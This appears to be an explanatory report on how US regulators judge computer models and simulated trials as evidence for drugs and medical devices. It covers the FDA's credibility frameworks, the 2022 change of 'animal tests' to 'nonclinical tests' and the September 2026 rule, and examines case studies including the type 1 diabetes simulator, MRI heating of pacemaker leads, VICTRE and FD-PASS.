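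Applicability is how relevant the validation evidence is to the model's proposed use. Tests of a 25 mm valve at resting blood flow are good evidence for predictions about the same valve at a slightly higher flow. They are weaker evidence for predictions about a 19 mm valve during exercise, and almost no evidence for predictions about blood clots, because a model can predict pressure correctly without representing clotting at all. A developer can therefore verify its software thoroughly and match every test measurement, yet still have little evidence for the claim it wants to make.

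### Judging a whole simulated trial

The valve model describes only a device. A simulated trial also needs a cohort of virtual patients and often a statistical model that converts a physical quantity into a clinical outcome. Some trials also include a model of the doctor. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that developers should test each of these parts, because a trial's results may be only as reliable as its weakest part. Their paper presents their own views, not FDA policy, but it applies the 2023 guidance step by step.

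One example is an imagined trial of how long a pacemaker lead (the wire that runs to the heart) would last. Engineers would first test real leads on the bench and compare the results with the device model. They would then build heart models from a few patients' scans and check the predicted heartbeat against each patient's recordings. After the patients received their pacemakers, X-ray video would show whether the leads moved as the combined device and heart model predicted. The engineers would separately test the part of the model that predicts a clinical outcome from lead motion. Finally, they would check whether heart function varied across the virtual cohort as it does in real patients.

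The clinical outcome model may be the hardest part to support. Pathmanathan and colleagues knew of no simulated device trial for which anyone had validated a clinical outcome model or a model of doctors on independent data.

Modellers validate a cohort in two main ways. If each virtual patient represents a real person, they can build it from some of that person's data and predict the rest. One team did this with seven models of the heart's left atrium. Doctors had paced each patient's heart in two ways, and the team used one set of recordings to fit the model and the other to test it. Synthetic patients don't represent real people, so modellers can only compare the cohort's averages and spread with those of a real population.

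A virtual cohort can sometimes be useful even if it varies more or less than real patients do. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that a cohort with the right average but too little variation might help to plan a real trial but not replace one. Too much variation may be acceptable in a safety test, where including extreme patients matters even if a few are unrealistic.

In VICTRE, a simulated trial of breast imaging, a virtual cohort reproduced the result of an earlier human trial. Such a match doesn't prove that a model is right, because two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model overestimates how far a device moves and underestimates how much harm the movement causes. It could predict the right number of injuries for that device but the wrong number for a new one that moves less and presses harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore want population comparisons to support tests of a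 model's separate parts, not replace them.

Companies usually recruit only as many patients as they need for a statistically reliable result. If virtual patients replace some of the real ones, the simulation has to reproduce everything the missing patients would have shown, including side effects. Suppose a device injures one patient in a hundred in a way nobody anticipated. A trial of 300 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the company enrols 100 people and simulates the other 200, the chance falls to about 63%, because the virtual patients cannot suffer an injury that the model leaves out.

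### A worked assessment of a drug interaction

Many drugs depend on the liver enzyme CYP3A4 to break them down. Other drugs inhibit this enzyme, so a patient who takes both may end up with far too much of the first drug in the blood. Developers usually study such interactions in volunteers, but a model can sometimes replace one of these studies.

Take an invented blood-pressure drug. The developer has already given it to volunteers with a strong inhibitor that blocks nearly all of the enzyme's activity, and their exposure (the total amount of drug in the blood over time) rose fivefold. It now wants to predict the effect of a moderate inhibitor without another human study. Leaving aside the enzyme in the gut wall, the basic relationship is

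exposure ratio = 1 / (f × a + (1 − f))

where f is the share of the drug that the enzyme normally clears and a is the share of the enzyme's activity that remains. With the strong inhibitor, a is close to zero, so a fivefold rise implies that f is 0.8. If the moderate inhibitor leaves 30% of the activity, exposure should rise by a factor of 1 / (0.24 + 0.2), or about 2.3. If the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the rise could be anywhere from 2.8-fold to 1.9-fold. A full model would add the gut, the timing of doses and differences between patients. The completed table might look like this:

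| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Question of interest | How should doctors change the dose for patients who also take this moderate CYP3A4 inhibitor? |
| Context of use | The model predicts the rise in exposure, in place of a study in volunteers. Its data come from laboratory tests and early human trials, including the study with the strong inhibitor. |
| Model influence | Medium. No one has measured this interaction, but the strong-inhibitor study shows how large it could plausibly be. |
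| Consequence of wrong decision | Medium. Too much of the drug causes dizziness and fainting, which doctors can notice and reverse. Too little leaves blood pressure high. |
| Model risk | Medium, because both ratings are medium. |
| Model impact | Medium. The developer would otherwise run a study in volunteers, but regulators already review models of this type. |
| Technical criteria | The model must predict the inhibitor's known effects on six other drugs to within 25%. The proposed dose must keep exposure between 0.8 and 1.5 times normal across the whole range of uncertainty. |
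| Appropriateness | The enzyme's role is well understood, and human data exist for a stronger version of the same interaction. |
| Evaluation | All six predictions were within 25%. At half the usual dose, exposure would be 0.96 to 1.39 times normal. |
| Outcome | The team accepts the results as evidence and proposes halving the dose. |

The last entry is the developer's own conclusion, which regulators can reject. The second technical criterion follows Pathmanathan and colleagues' suggestion that modellers show whether uncertainty would change the study's conclusion. Here the predicted rise is quite uncertain, but half the usual dose is acceptable throughout the predicted range.

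Now suppose that exposure of 1.3 times normal could cause a fatal heart rhythm. The consequence of a wrong decision would be high, and the developer would probably have to rate the model risk as high too. The proposed dose would also fail, because exposure could reach 1.39 times normal. The model and its predictions have not changed, but the developer would now need either much better data on the inhibitor or the human study it hoped to avoid.

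### Replacing animal tests, and the unfinished AI guidance

In March 2026 the FDA published a draft, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), on validating alternatives to animal tests. These include cell cultures, miniature organs on chips and computer simulations. The draft has four criteria:

- **Context of use.** The developer states which decision the method will inform, such as the first dose to give people or how closely to monitor them.
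- **Human biological relevance.** The developer explains which features of the human body the method reproduces and how they relate to outcomes in trials. A cell-based test for liver damage, for instance, should contain the relevant types of liver cell.
- **Technical characterization.** The developer shows that the method is reliable and repeatable, and reports how well it predicts.
- **Fit-for-purpose.** The method helps the FDA make a decision. Where an established test exists, the developer should show that the new one characterises risk at least as well.

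The draft recommends comparing the new method with the established one on measures such as sensitivity and specificity. In a safety test, sensitivity is the share of harmful drugs that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless drugs that it clears. If the established test is an animal study that misses many of the drugs that harm people, a new method that performs only as well will also miss many. Results in humans are a better benchmark where they exist.

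The FDA can consider a method before it meets all of these criteria, and an unvalidated method can still count as part of the overall evidence about a drug. The FDA can also "qualify" a tool, which is a formal decision that developers may rely on it for a stated use. Non-animal tests for skin allergy gained acceptance partly because scientists understood how a chemical causes an allergic reaction, could check predictions about humans, and already had validated test guidelines. Much of the draft's technical advice concerns cells and equipment, so a company with a simulation would probably get more practical help from M15.

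The FDA's guidance on AI is less settled. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft, applies to drugs and biological products. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society, it describes a seven-step process that starts with the question of interest and the context of use, and bases model risk on influence and consequence, as M15 does. A Drug Discovery News timeline available in July 2026 still listed the guidance as awaiting a final version.

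That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had both left. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, said it was unclear who was leading the agency's overall work on AI. Following an executive order, the FDA has begun to call AI "super intelligence" on its web pages (2026), so later documents may use that name.

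### When the model is the only evidence

One question at the 2024 webinar was whether a company could win approval for a device in Class III, the FDA's highest risk category, with models alone if clinical testing were impractical. Donaldson answered that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel". Both the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision would be at or near the maximum.

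The framework would then call for very strong evidence that the model is right. The most relevant evidence comes from comparing the model's predictions with what happens to patients who have the device, but a company that cannot run a clinical trial will usually be unable to collect those data either. More generally, the FDA reports that good human data for validating device models are scarce and that many models have never been rigorously evaluated.

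Engineers have dealt with one problem of this kind in metal implants, which can absorb energy in an MRI scanner and heat the surrounding tissue. Predictions of this heating are very difficult to validate in patients, so engineers test the device model against the implant's behaviour in a salty gel. They then simulate the implant inside detailed whole-body models that earlier studies have evaluated. The gel test is informative because the same laws of electromagnetism apply in gel and in tissue.

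A substitute like the gel is much harder to find for a biological response, such as an immune reaction or a change in mood. An operator who cleared a brain edit using only a partial brain model would face this difficulty. A company in that position can try to narrow the question. For example, it might use a model alone to decide which implant size is most likely to crack, then test that size in the laboratory.

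It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. Donaldson thought a mixture of real and simulated patients would be easier to get approved than a simulation alone. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe one such method, in which fewer virtual patients count towards the result the more the simulated results differ from the real ones. This limits how far a bad model can distort the result, but it works only if some real people receive the device first.

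## What United States law accepts as evidence before human tests

A regulator can consider evidence from a model only if the law lets a developer submit it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 governs drugs. Congress passed it after a company sold a liquid medicine without testing it for toxicity. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent, and about a hundred people died. The amended act, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), bars anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The U.S. Code requires the application to include "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and whether it works.

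In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, Congress gave the FDA power to demand reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before a company tried a new drug on people. The reports had to be adequate to justify the proposed trial. The FDA has held that power for more than 60 years, as Clinical Leader's *FDA Introduces 'Nonclinical Tests' Term, Signaling A New Beginning* notes. Campaigners often date compulsory animal testing to 1938, as Species Unite's *Ask Your Senators to Support the FDA Modernization Act 3.0* does. Companies did test on animals to meet the requirement introduced that year, but its wording did not mention animal tests.

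The FDA's regulation was a little looser than the statute. The Center for a Humane Economy (2023), an advocacy group, quoted the regulation in a letter asking the agency to rewrite it. It required a company to supply adequate information from studies "involving laboratory animals or in vitro", and to have concluded from them that the trial was "reasonably safe". "In vitro" covers tests on cells and other material outside a living body. Read literally, the "or" allowed an application with no animal data, though reviewers normally expected some. The regulation did not mention simulation.

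Even so, the FDA was already accepting computer predictions for some narrow questions. Its web page on alternatives to animal tests, *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, lists 2018 guidance on using computational methods to judge whether impurities in a drug might cause mutations, which is a much narrower question than whether the drug itself is safe to give to a person.

### The words Congress replaced in 2022

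The change in the statute began with the U.S. Senate's *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* (2022). The Senate passed the bill in September 2022, and in December Congress put a slightly reworded version into a large spending law, as section 3209 of Public Law 117-328. It replaced three pieces of text:

| What the company submits | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that justify a first human trial | "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" | "nonclinical tests" |
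| Tables of the underlying data | from "animal" or human studies | from "nonclinical tests" or human studies |
| Evidence for a biosimilar, which is a near-copy of an approved biological drug | animal studies, including an assessment of toxicity | an assessment of toxicity, which may rely on laboratory comparisons or on human studies |

CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the code, records the first two replacements in its amendment notes.

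Congress also defined the new term "nonclinical test". According to FDA slides, it means a test conducted "in vitro, in silico, or in chemico, or a nonhuman in vivo ...". "In chemico" refers to chemical reactions studied without cells. The definition's examples include cell-based assays, organ chips and computer modeling. The test may take place before or during the human trials, so a simulation run alongside phase 1 also counts.

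If a company's drug binds a human protein that rats and monkeys lack, an animal study would reveal little about the effects of that binding. The company could instead submit tests on human cells and a simulation of how the drug spreads through the body. Before 2022, a cautious lawyer might have worried that such a submission lacked the animal tests named in the statute. A reviewer can still reject the submission today, but would need to explain what evidence is missing.

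Under the amendment, companies may still run conventional animal studies, which fall under the term "nonhuman in vivo test", and the FDA may still rely on them. Congress also kept the requirement that the reports be adequate to justify the human trial. A poor simulation or a badly run rat study legally counts as a nonclinical test, but neither meets that requirement. Reviewers still decide whether a particular model is good enough, with help from frameworks such as M15.

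The amended provisions deal mainly with what a company submits to start human trials, and approval to sell a new drug still depends on evidence from people. The change does not apply to devices, because Congress put the definition in section 505 of the act, which governs drugs. Separate device law covers simulated heart valves and pacemaker leads, as it did the insulin-pump algorithms for which the FDA accepted the diabetes simulator in 2008, 14 years before the amendment.

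### The roadmap and its first year

Congress did not order the FDA to update its regulations to match the new statute, and the agency kept the old wording for almost four years. In April 2025, before changing them, the FDA announced a roadmap for reducing animal tests, starting with tests of monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins designed to bind one target in the body.

Antibodies were a sensible place to start because one designed for a human protein may not bind the animal version, and the animal's immune system may attack it as foreign. Animal tests are also expensive. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites the agency's figures of 144 primates for a typical antibody programme and up to $50,000 for each animal, which is up to $7.2 million for the primates alone.

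The roadmap encouraged companies to include data from cells, organ chips and computer models in their applications to begin human trials, and indicated that those with strong non-animal data might receive a faster review. The announcement suggested that software could simulate how an antibody spreads through the body and "reliably predict side effects" from this distribution and the antibody's molecular make-up. It cited no case in which software had done so, and predicting a drug's effects is usually harder than predicting where it goes.

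The agency also aimed to launch a pilot within a year in which selected antibody developers would rely mainly on non-animal tests. In April 2026 the FDA announced that it had met its key first-year goals, but it did not list the pilot among its achievements. It did list draft guidance on reducing or eliminating primate tests for antibodies, a searchable database of accepted alternatives, and the first AI-based drug development tool to gain formal qualification. That tool, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists score liver biopsies from people already in trials. The agency offered it as a demonstration of in silico models, but it does not simulate a patient or replace an animal test.

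*Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (Craven, 2026) quotes the first-year report's description of the initiative as "already saving lives—both human and animal". Shorter primate studies would certainly spare animals, but the claim about human lives is much harder to support because most of the listed actions are guidance documents, databases and new procedures. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare harm to volunteers under the old and new approaches, and a year is a short time to collect such data.

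Simulations have so far played a small part in ISTAND, the FDA's programme for new kinds of tools that do not fit its older qualification routes. According to slides by Blinova, algorithms and in silico methods made up 7% of submissions as of 25 February 2026, compared with 40% for organ chips and similar cell systems and 31% for AI tools. By then the FDA had accepted 16 of 49 letters of intent, an early step, and two of five qualification plans. No tool had completed the process.

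However, a company can submit a simulation without first getting the tool qualified. Hogan Lovells' *FDA draft guidance operationalizes animal testing phaseout*, a law firm's reading of the March 2026 draft guidance, concludes that the FDA may care less about formal qualification than about whether a method is validated well enough for its stated use in a given application. If so, the empty final column in the ISTAND figures is a poor measure of how often reviewers accept models, though it suggests that few developers have tried to get a simulation approved for general use.

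### The September 2026 rule

On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule to align its regulations with the statute. The rule replaces terms such as "animal tests" and "animal studies" with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies", and adds a definition based on the 2022 law. The Cancer Letter's *HHS issues direct final rule to reduce reliance on animal testing* (2026) says the rule ends animal testing's status as the default safety test. The FDA stressed that the rule does not prohibit animal studies, change the standard of evidence or impose new requirements on developers.

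The FDA used a "direct final rule", a shortcut for changes it expects nobody to oppose. The agency publishes the final text without proposing it first, and withdraws it if anyone submits a significant adverse comment, roughly one that gives a serious reason why the rule is wrong or unworkable. The FDA published a companion proposal at the same time so that it could continue through the slower ordinary process if it had to withdraw the rule.

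The rule was not yet in force on 5 December 2026. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) gives 7 December as the last day for comments and 4 February 2027 as the earliest date the rule could take effect. The FDA had not withdrawn it by early December, but objections often arrive near a deadline. In October, Nexithon Technologies prematurely treated the new definitions as already in force. The statute has applied since 2022 regardless of the rule, so a company can submit a simulation now without waiting for February.

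With the rule, the FDA launched a database of 25 examples of non-animal methods, drawn from its published reviews of drug applications. A developer can look up a method that reviewers have already considered and see what it was for, which is probably more helpful than a change of terminology. The examples include tests on cells, so the total doesn't show how many simulations the FDA has relied on.

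### The bill that would require the change

Rise for Animals points out that a later administration could reverse the rule. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who presented the rule, is already leaving. Sara Brenner will return to the post, according to *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

The U.S. Senate bill *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* would make the change harder to undo. It would give the FDA one year to replace references to animal tests, data, studies and models in its regulations. The bill lists 21 provisions to revise and covers any others that must be revised to match. The new wording would take effect as soon as it was published, so an adverse comment could not delay it. The bill would also correct an error in the 2022 spending law, which added two different subsections labeled (z) to section 505.

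The bill and the rule cover mostly the same regulations. Nexithon Technologies lists five parts of the regulations that the rule amends. The Senate's bill names four of them and also includes a provision on over-the-counter drugs, in a part that is not on the list. If Congress passed the bill after the rule took effect, the FDA would probably have little work left to do.

The Senate passed its bill in December 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a separate bill, the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), on 20 July 2026 with the same one-year deadline. Neither can go to the president until both chambers pass the same bill. In August, the law firm Akin Gump called the path forward for the year's FDA bills unclear in its briefing *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026). The act had not become law by early December. If it doesn't become law before this Congress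 ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would need to introduce it again. They might also attach it to the law that renews the fees companies pay for FDA reviews, which Congress has to pass by the end of September 2027.

### Whether the wording has outrun the science

Supporters of the change cite accuracy as well as animal welfare. Representative Buddy Carter, who sponsored the House bill, said harmless methods exist that are "more predictive of human outcomes", according to Ripon Advance's *Carter, Buchanan unveil bipartisan FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2025). Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, argued that human-based tests may catch dangers that animal tests miss. The agency often says that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal studies never win approval. That figure is a reason to look for better tests, but it is not evidence that any particular simulation is better.

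A subcommittee of the FDA's Science Board, which advises the agency, has been more guarded. Its report describes the new methods as "a possible way" to assess human risk faster and more accurately. Their success will depend on the method and the type of harm. For example, software that recognises DNA-damaging impurities can work well, but that does not make a simulation of the immune system more reliable.

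The gaps are largest for slow and complicated harms. Craven reports on a paper by Yiting Lei and colleagues, who strongly support the roadmap but find few validated alternatives to animal tests for harm to a fetus, cancer after long exposure, or long-term organ damage. They say these gaps force companies to keep using animals. They describe the March 2026 draft guidance as making non-animal methods the "conceptual default" for regulators. That seems too strong for a nonbinding draft, especially since the September rule does not favour any method.

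RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* describes comments from drug companies and laboratory-animal groups on separate draft guidance about cancer drugs. They want the FDA to stay flexible about when a developer should rely on animal tests and when other data are enough. Some commenters have a commercial interest in animal research, but the request is reasonable while the alternatives are so uneven.

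Diamantas said that the rule would support animal studies "when they remain appropriate" and "validated alternatives". Rise for Animals objects that this is a double standard, because new methods must be validated while animal tests never had to be. I think the complaint is fair and is a reason to check animal tests against human results as strictly as models, but it doesn't justify relying on an unchecked model.

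### A model as grounds for the first human test

Under the amended statute, a company can use a simulation to help justify giving a drug to people for the first time. The screening proposal would likewise use a partial brain model to help justify running an edit on a whole emulated mind.

American drug law would probably not govern such an edit, since it covers products that act on the bodies of people and other animals. The 2022 amendment is therefore a precedent only by analogy. In it, Congress accepted computer models as one kind of evidence for starting a test that might hurt someone. Congress did not specify how good the model must be, which is the harder question for brain edits too.

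Under a rule like the one for drugs, an operator would have to show that the partial model's result justified running the edit on a whole mind. FDA reviewers can stop a drug trial if the evidence falls short. No one has that job for emulated brains, so the operator would also decide whether the evidence was good enough.

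## Virtual trials of medical devices compared with human results

Simulated trials have their strongest record in medical devices. Among the best-known cases, the diabetes simulator and simulations of implant heating have replaced tests that companies would otherwise have had to run. VICTRE, the breast-imaging trial, and FD-PASS, the brain-aneurysm trial, instead repeated human trials whose results were already available, so they tested the method but did not reduce testing on patients.

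### The diabetes simulator

The simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008 in place of animal trials has four parts, according to *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*: a virtual patient, a glucose sensor with realistic errors, the algorithm under test and a pump. The sensor passes a glucose reading to the algorithm, which chooses a dose, and the pump delivers it under the virtual patient's skin. The patient's equations then give the glucose level at the next reading. Greatly simplified, they add up

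change in blood glucose = release by the liver + absorption from food − use by the body − loss in urine

Insulin lowers the liver's release of glucose and raises the body's use of it. Injected insulin takes a while to reach the blood, and a badly designed algorithm keeps adding more during the delay because glucose readings are still high, so glucose later falls too far. An engineer can find this fault in a computer simulation before anyone wears the pump.

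The developers drew the parameters of the 2008 virtual patients from a joint distribution, which accounts for how the parameters vary together. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, a 2019 paper by Resalat and colleagues, the developers created the 100 adults first, around a typical insulin sensitivity. They then changed that sensitivity to create the adolescents and children.

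The 2008 version of the simulator underestimated low blood sugar, the main danger of too much insulin. An algorithm that gave slightly too much insulin could therefore look safe in the simulator and still cause dangerous lows in patients. Developers still had to test each algorithm on people under medical supervision, where doctors could catch such a problem. In 2013 the simulator's developers changed how it models insulin's action at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it drops.

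Both versions also ignored the time of day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. In real patients, insulin sensitivity changes over the day and glucose often rises around dawn. The 2017 version added these effects. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a review from September 2026, reports that this version's daily curves closely matched readings from sensors worn by real patients.

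Visentin and colleagues validated the 2013 version of the simulator and later introduced the 2017 version, so people who worked on the simulator did much of the checking, years after the FDA's decision. However, the simulator's predictions about a new algorithm come before that algorithm's first human trial, which makes this the clearest case of a virtual cohort being used as a screen.

*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* says the FDA now also accepts the simulator in place of preclinical trials for some modified insulins and glucose sensors, in addition to pump algorithms. The original equations alone could not predict how quickly degludec, a long-acting insulin, would enter the blood, so the modellers first had to build a new component from data on patients who had taken repeated doses of it.

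*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the simulator doesn't represent exercise, which can lower blood sugar sharply. Resalat and colleagues built a separate virtual population that includes exercise, using data from 20 patients who ate various meals and did aerobic exercise. They checked it by making virtual twins of the same 20 patients and comparing how long each patient and their twin spent in the target glucose range, which was an easier test than one on new patients would have been.

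Developers don't always use the full cohort. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, tested an algorithm on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children from an open-source version of the simulator that has 30 patients. If an algorithm would harm one adult in twenty, there is about a 60% chance that 10 randomly chosen virtual adults would include none who would be harmed. With 100 adults, the chance of missing the problem would be below 1%, provided the model can produce the harm at all.

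### Heating of implant leads in MRI scanners

A pacemaker lead is a long wire that acts as an antenna in an MRI scanner. The scanner's radio waves drive a current along it, which heats the heart muscle around the tip. Enough heat can damage the muscle so badly that the pacemaker can no longer trigger a beat.

To predict the heating, engineers measure how strongly the tip responds to an electric field at each point along the lead. They then compute the field inside a virtual body lying in the scanner and combine the two:

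temperature rise ∝ | ∫ S(z) E(z) dz |²

Here z is the position along the lead, E(z) is the field there, S(z) is the tip's response to a field at that point, and the integral adds up the contributions over the lead's length. If the response and the field strength are the same everywhere and the field points the same way along the whole lead, the contributions add up, and doubling the field quadruples the heating. If the field instead reverses halfway, they cancel and the tip barely warms. Two patients with the same pacemaker in the same scanner could therefore face very different risks if their surgeons routed the leads differently.

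A human trial is a poor way to find the combinations of body size, lead route and position in the scanner that make an MRI scan dangerous for someone with a pacemaker. In 2011 the FDA approved Medtronic's Revo, the first pacemaker in the United States designed to work safely during some MRI scans. Medtronic had modelled the heating and had also run a randomised trial of 464 patients, in which nobody had a complication caused by the scan. But 200 scans without a complication can only rule out complication rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A simulation can cover thousands of these combinations, including the worst ones, which no ethics committee would let researchers deliberately test on volunteers.

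Simulating how much an MRI scan heats a pacemaker lead replaces deliberate worst-case tests on people, and engineers do it before patients with the new implant enter a scanner. The manufacturer usually does the modelling and compares it with measurements in gel, and the FDA reviews the results. The comparison with humans is indirect. Doctors can't put a thermometer at the tip of a patient's lead, so they check whether the pacemaker needs a higher voltage to trigger a beat after the scan. A trial without complications is consistent with a prediction of slight heating, but the model might still have been wrong by a factor of two. Confidence in these models therefore comes mostly from the gel tests.

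### VICTRE and the breast-imaging trial it repeated

A mammogram is a flat x-ray image, so healthy tissue can overlap a tumour and hide it. Digital breast tomosynthesis takes x-rays from many angles and turns them into a stack of thin slices. Between 2012 and 2016, a human trial compared the two on a Siemens machine to support an application to the FDA to use tomosynthesis in place of mammography. Badano, Graff and colleagues, all at the FDA, repeated that trial in simulation in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018).

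The human trial analysed 326 women, 104 of whom had cancer, and 31 radiologists read the images. Each woman had both kinds of scan and so received two doses of radiation. *In silico imaging clinical trials* reports that more than 400 women were exposed twice.

Badano and colleagues generated 3,000 virtual breasts, with fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels placed at random inside an outline, and discarded 14 after computing errors. They compressed each breast with mechanics software and put lesions into about two-thirds of them. Each lesion was either a spiky mass 5 mm across or a cluster of five calcium specks, which can be a sign of cancer. They then used software to trace x-rays through the tissue, based on the known physics of how x-rays scatter and lose energy. Thirty computer programs read the images in place of the radiologists.

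The endpoint was the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with cancer than to a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect reading gives 1.

| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions, simulated | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 |
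| All lesions, human trial | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
| Masses, simulated | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 |
| Masses, human trial | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Calcium specks, simulated | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 |
| Calcium specks, human trial | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |

On the main question, the simulation correctly found that tomosynthesis was better, by an amount well within the uncertainty range of the human result (about 0.01 to 0.08). Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would have made a similar decision from the simulated data. Later human studies also favour tomosynthesis. The review *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnostics* reports that radiologists in the Oslo screening trial found 40% more invasive cancers using tomosynthesis together with a flat image computed from the same scan than using mammography.

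The two trials' estimates for calcium specks point in opposite directions. The human estimate is too imprecise to establish that tomosynthesis is worse at finding them, but it is hard to reconcile with the simulated gain. Badano and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because their virtual patients kept perfectly still, which would leave tiny specks sharper than in a real scan, and because the human trial counted any lesion with some calcium as calcified.

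They also treat the results as consistent because masses gained more than specks in both trials. This agreement is weaker than it appears because the virtual specks were so easy to see that ordinary mammography already scored 0.971, which left room for a gain of at most 0.029. Masses started at 0.830 and had far more room to improve.

The mix of lesions also affects the comparison. Half the simulated lesions were calcified specks, whereas the human trial had 85 masses and only 29 calcified lesions. Reweighting the simulated gains to the human mix raises the overall gain from 0.059 to roughly 0.074. That is still just within the uncertainty of the human result, but the headline figures match so closely partly because the simulated trial had a larger share of calcified lesions.

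Badano and colleagues took some precautions against tuning the simulation to match the human result. During development, they adjusted the lesions until mammography performed about as well as in published reports, but they did not analyse tomosynthesis in that phase. They also fixed all the models before the pilot study. The size of the gain from tomosynthesis was therefore not built in, although the human result already existed when they ran the simulation.

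The computer readers had an easier task than radiologists, because they were given the exact location of each possible lesion and only had to determine whether one was there. The simulation also left out the 15% of human lesions that were neither masses nor specks. But it was faster than the human trial, taking 1.75 years instead of about four, and Badano and colleagues estimate that it used a third of the resources. A similar study run before a human trial might reduce the number of women who need two doses of radiation.

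### FD-PASS and treatment for brain aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. A flow diverter is a tube of fine metal mesh that a doctor places in the artery across the neck of the bulge. The blood inside the bulge slows and clots, and ideally the aneurysm closes off for good. *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights* (Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues, 2021) simulated one such device, the Pipeline, in 82 real aneurysm shapes at normal and at high blood pressure. The FDA had approved the Pipeline in 2011.

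Their equations describe how blood flows around the mesh. Nobody understands the body's long-term response well enough to simulate whether an aneurysm will have closed a year later, so they used a stand-in. They counted a treatment as successful if the average speed of the blood inside the aneurysm fell by more than 35%. That threshold came from an earlier study of 12 patients. They then compared their success rates with the closure rates in three human studies of the same device:

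| Study | Aneurysms | Average size | Time after treatment | Success or closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-PASS, normal blood pressure | 82 | 9.1 mm | not modelled | 82.9% |
| FD-PASS, high blood pressure | 82 | 9.1 mm | not modelled | 67.1% |
| PUFS | 109 | 18.2 mm | 6 months | 73.6% |
| PUFS | 109 | 18.2 mm | 1 year | 86.8% |
| PUFS | 109 | 18.2 mm | 5 years | 95.2% |
| ASPIRe | 207 | 14.5 mm | 7.8 months (median) | 74.8% |
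| PREMIER | 141 | 5.0 mm | 1 year | 76.8% |

Slightly more than half of the people in the human studies had high blood pressure. Averaging the two simulated groups gives a closure rate of 75%, close to the rates in ASPIRe, PREMIER and PUFS at six months. But closure in PUFS kept rising, and nothing in the simulation determines which follow-up time its result should match. The simulated rate is 20 percentage points below the five-year PUFS figure. The aneurysms treated in PUFS were also twice as wide on average as those in the simulation, and nearly all PUFS patients received more than one device, whereas each virtual patient received one.

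A matching rate also doesn't show that the model picks out the right aneurysms. Any threshold that passed three-quarters of the cases would match equally well, even if it passed the wrong ones. Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues tried two other published criteria and got 78% and 83%, so the result doesn't depend on a single criterion. They could not check individual predictions because none of the 82 people had received a flow diverter.

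The subgroup results are probably better evidence for the model. In simulated patients with normal blood pressure, treatment succeeded in 92% of aneurysms without a branch artery growing out of them and 71% of those with one. Doctors had already seen more failures in aneurysms with such branches, and the simulation reproduced the pattern from blood flow alone.

The lower success rate at high blood pressure comes closest to a new prediction, since none of the three human studies had reported it. Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues could isolate the effect by simulating the same artery at normal and high blood pressure. However, they based the normal flow patterns on 17 healthy adults with an average age of 28, while the aneurysm patients averaged about 55. They argue that the age gap made little difference. They also planned to follow real patients for a year after treatment and compare them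 with their digital twins, which would be a much stronger test.

The team that built FD-PASS also ran the comparison. Its senior author, Alejandro Frangi, co-founded a company called adsilico, according to FAU's *Keynote*, a speaker biography. However, he says in the University of Leeds' *Pioneering safer, cheaper and quicker clinical trials with AI 'digital twins'* that the need for confirmatory human trials is unlikely to change soon, and that simulation should find as many ways for a device to fail as possible before the device reaches people.

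### A valve simulation that underestimated leaks

Newer work has used far larger cohorts. In transcatheter aortic valve implantation, a doctor threads a folded replacement valve through an artery to the heart, where it expands inside the diseased valve. Blood can leak back through gaps around the edge of the new valve. *Feasibility of large-scale in silico transcatheter aortic valve implantation trials* (Verstraeten, van Driel and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 virtual patients with 50 real patients from an earlier clinical study.

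Detailed simulations of this procedure can take up to seven days each, and earlier studies had typically covered one to seven patients. Verstraeten and colleagues simplified the model by treating the valve as an expanding cylinder and the diseased valve flaps as springs. This allowed them to run nearly 29,000 simulations, trying about 50 combinations of settings, such as how deep the doctor places the valve, for each patient.

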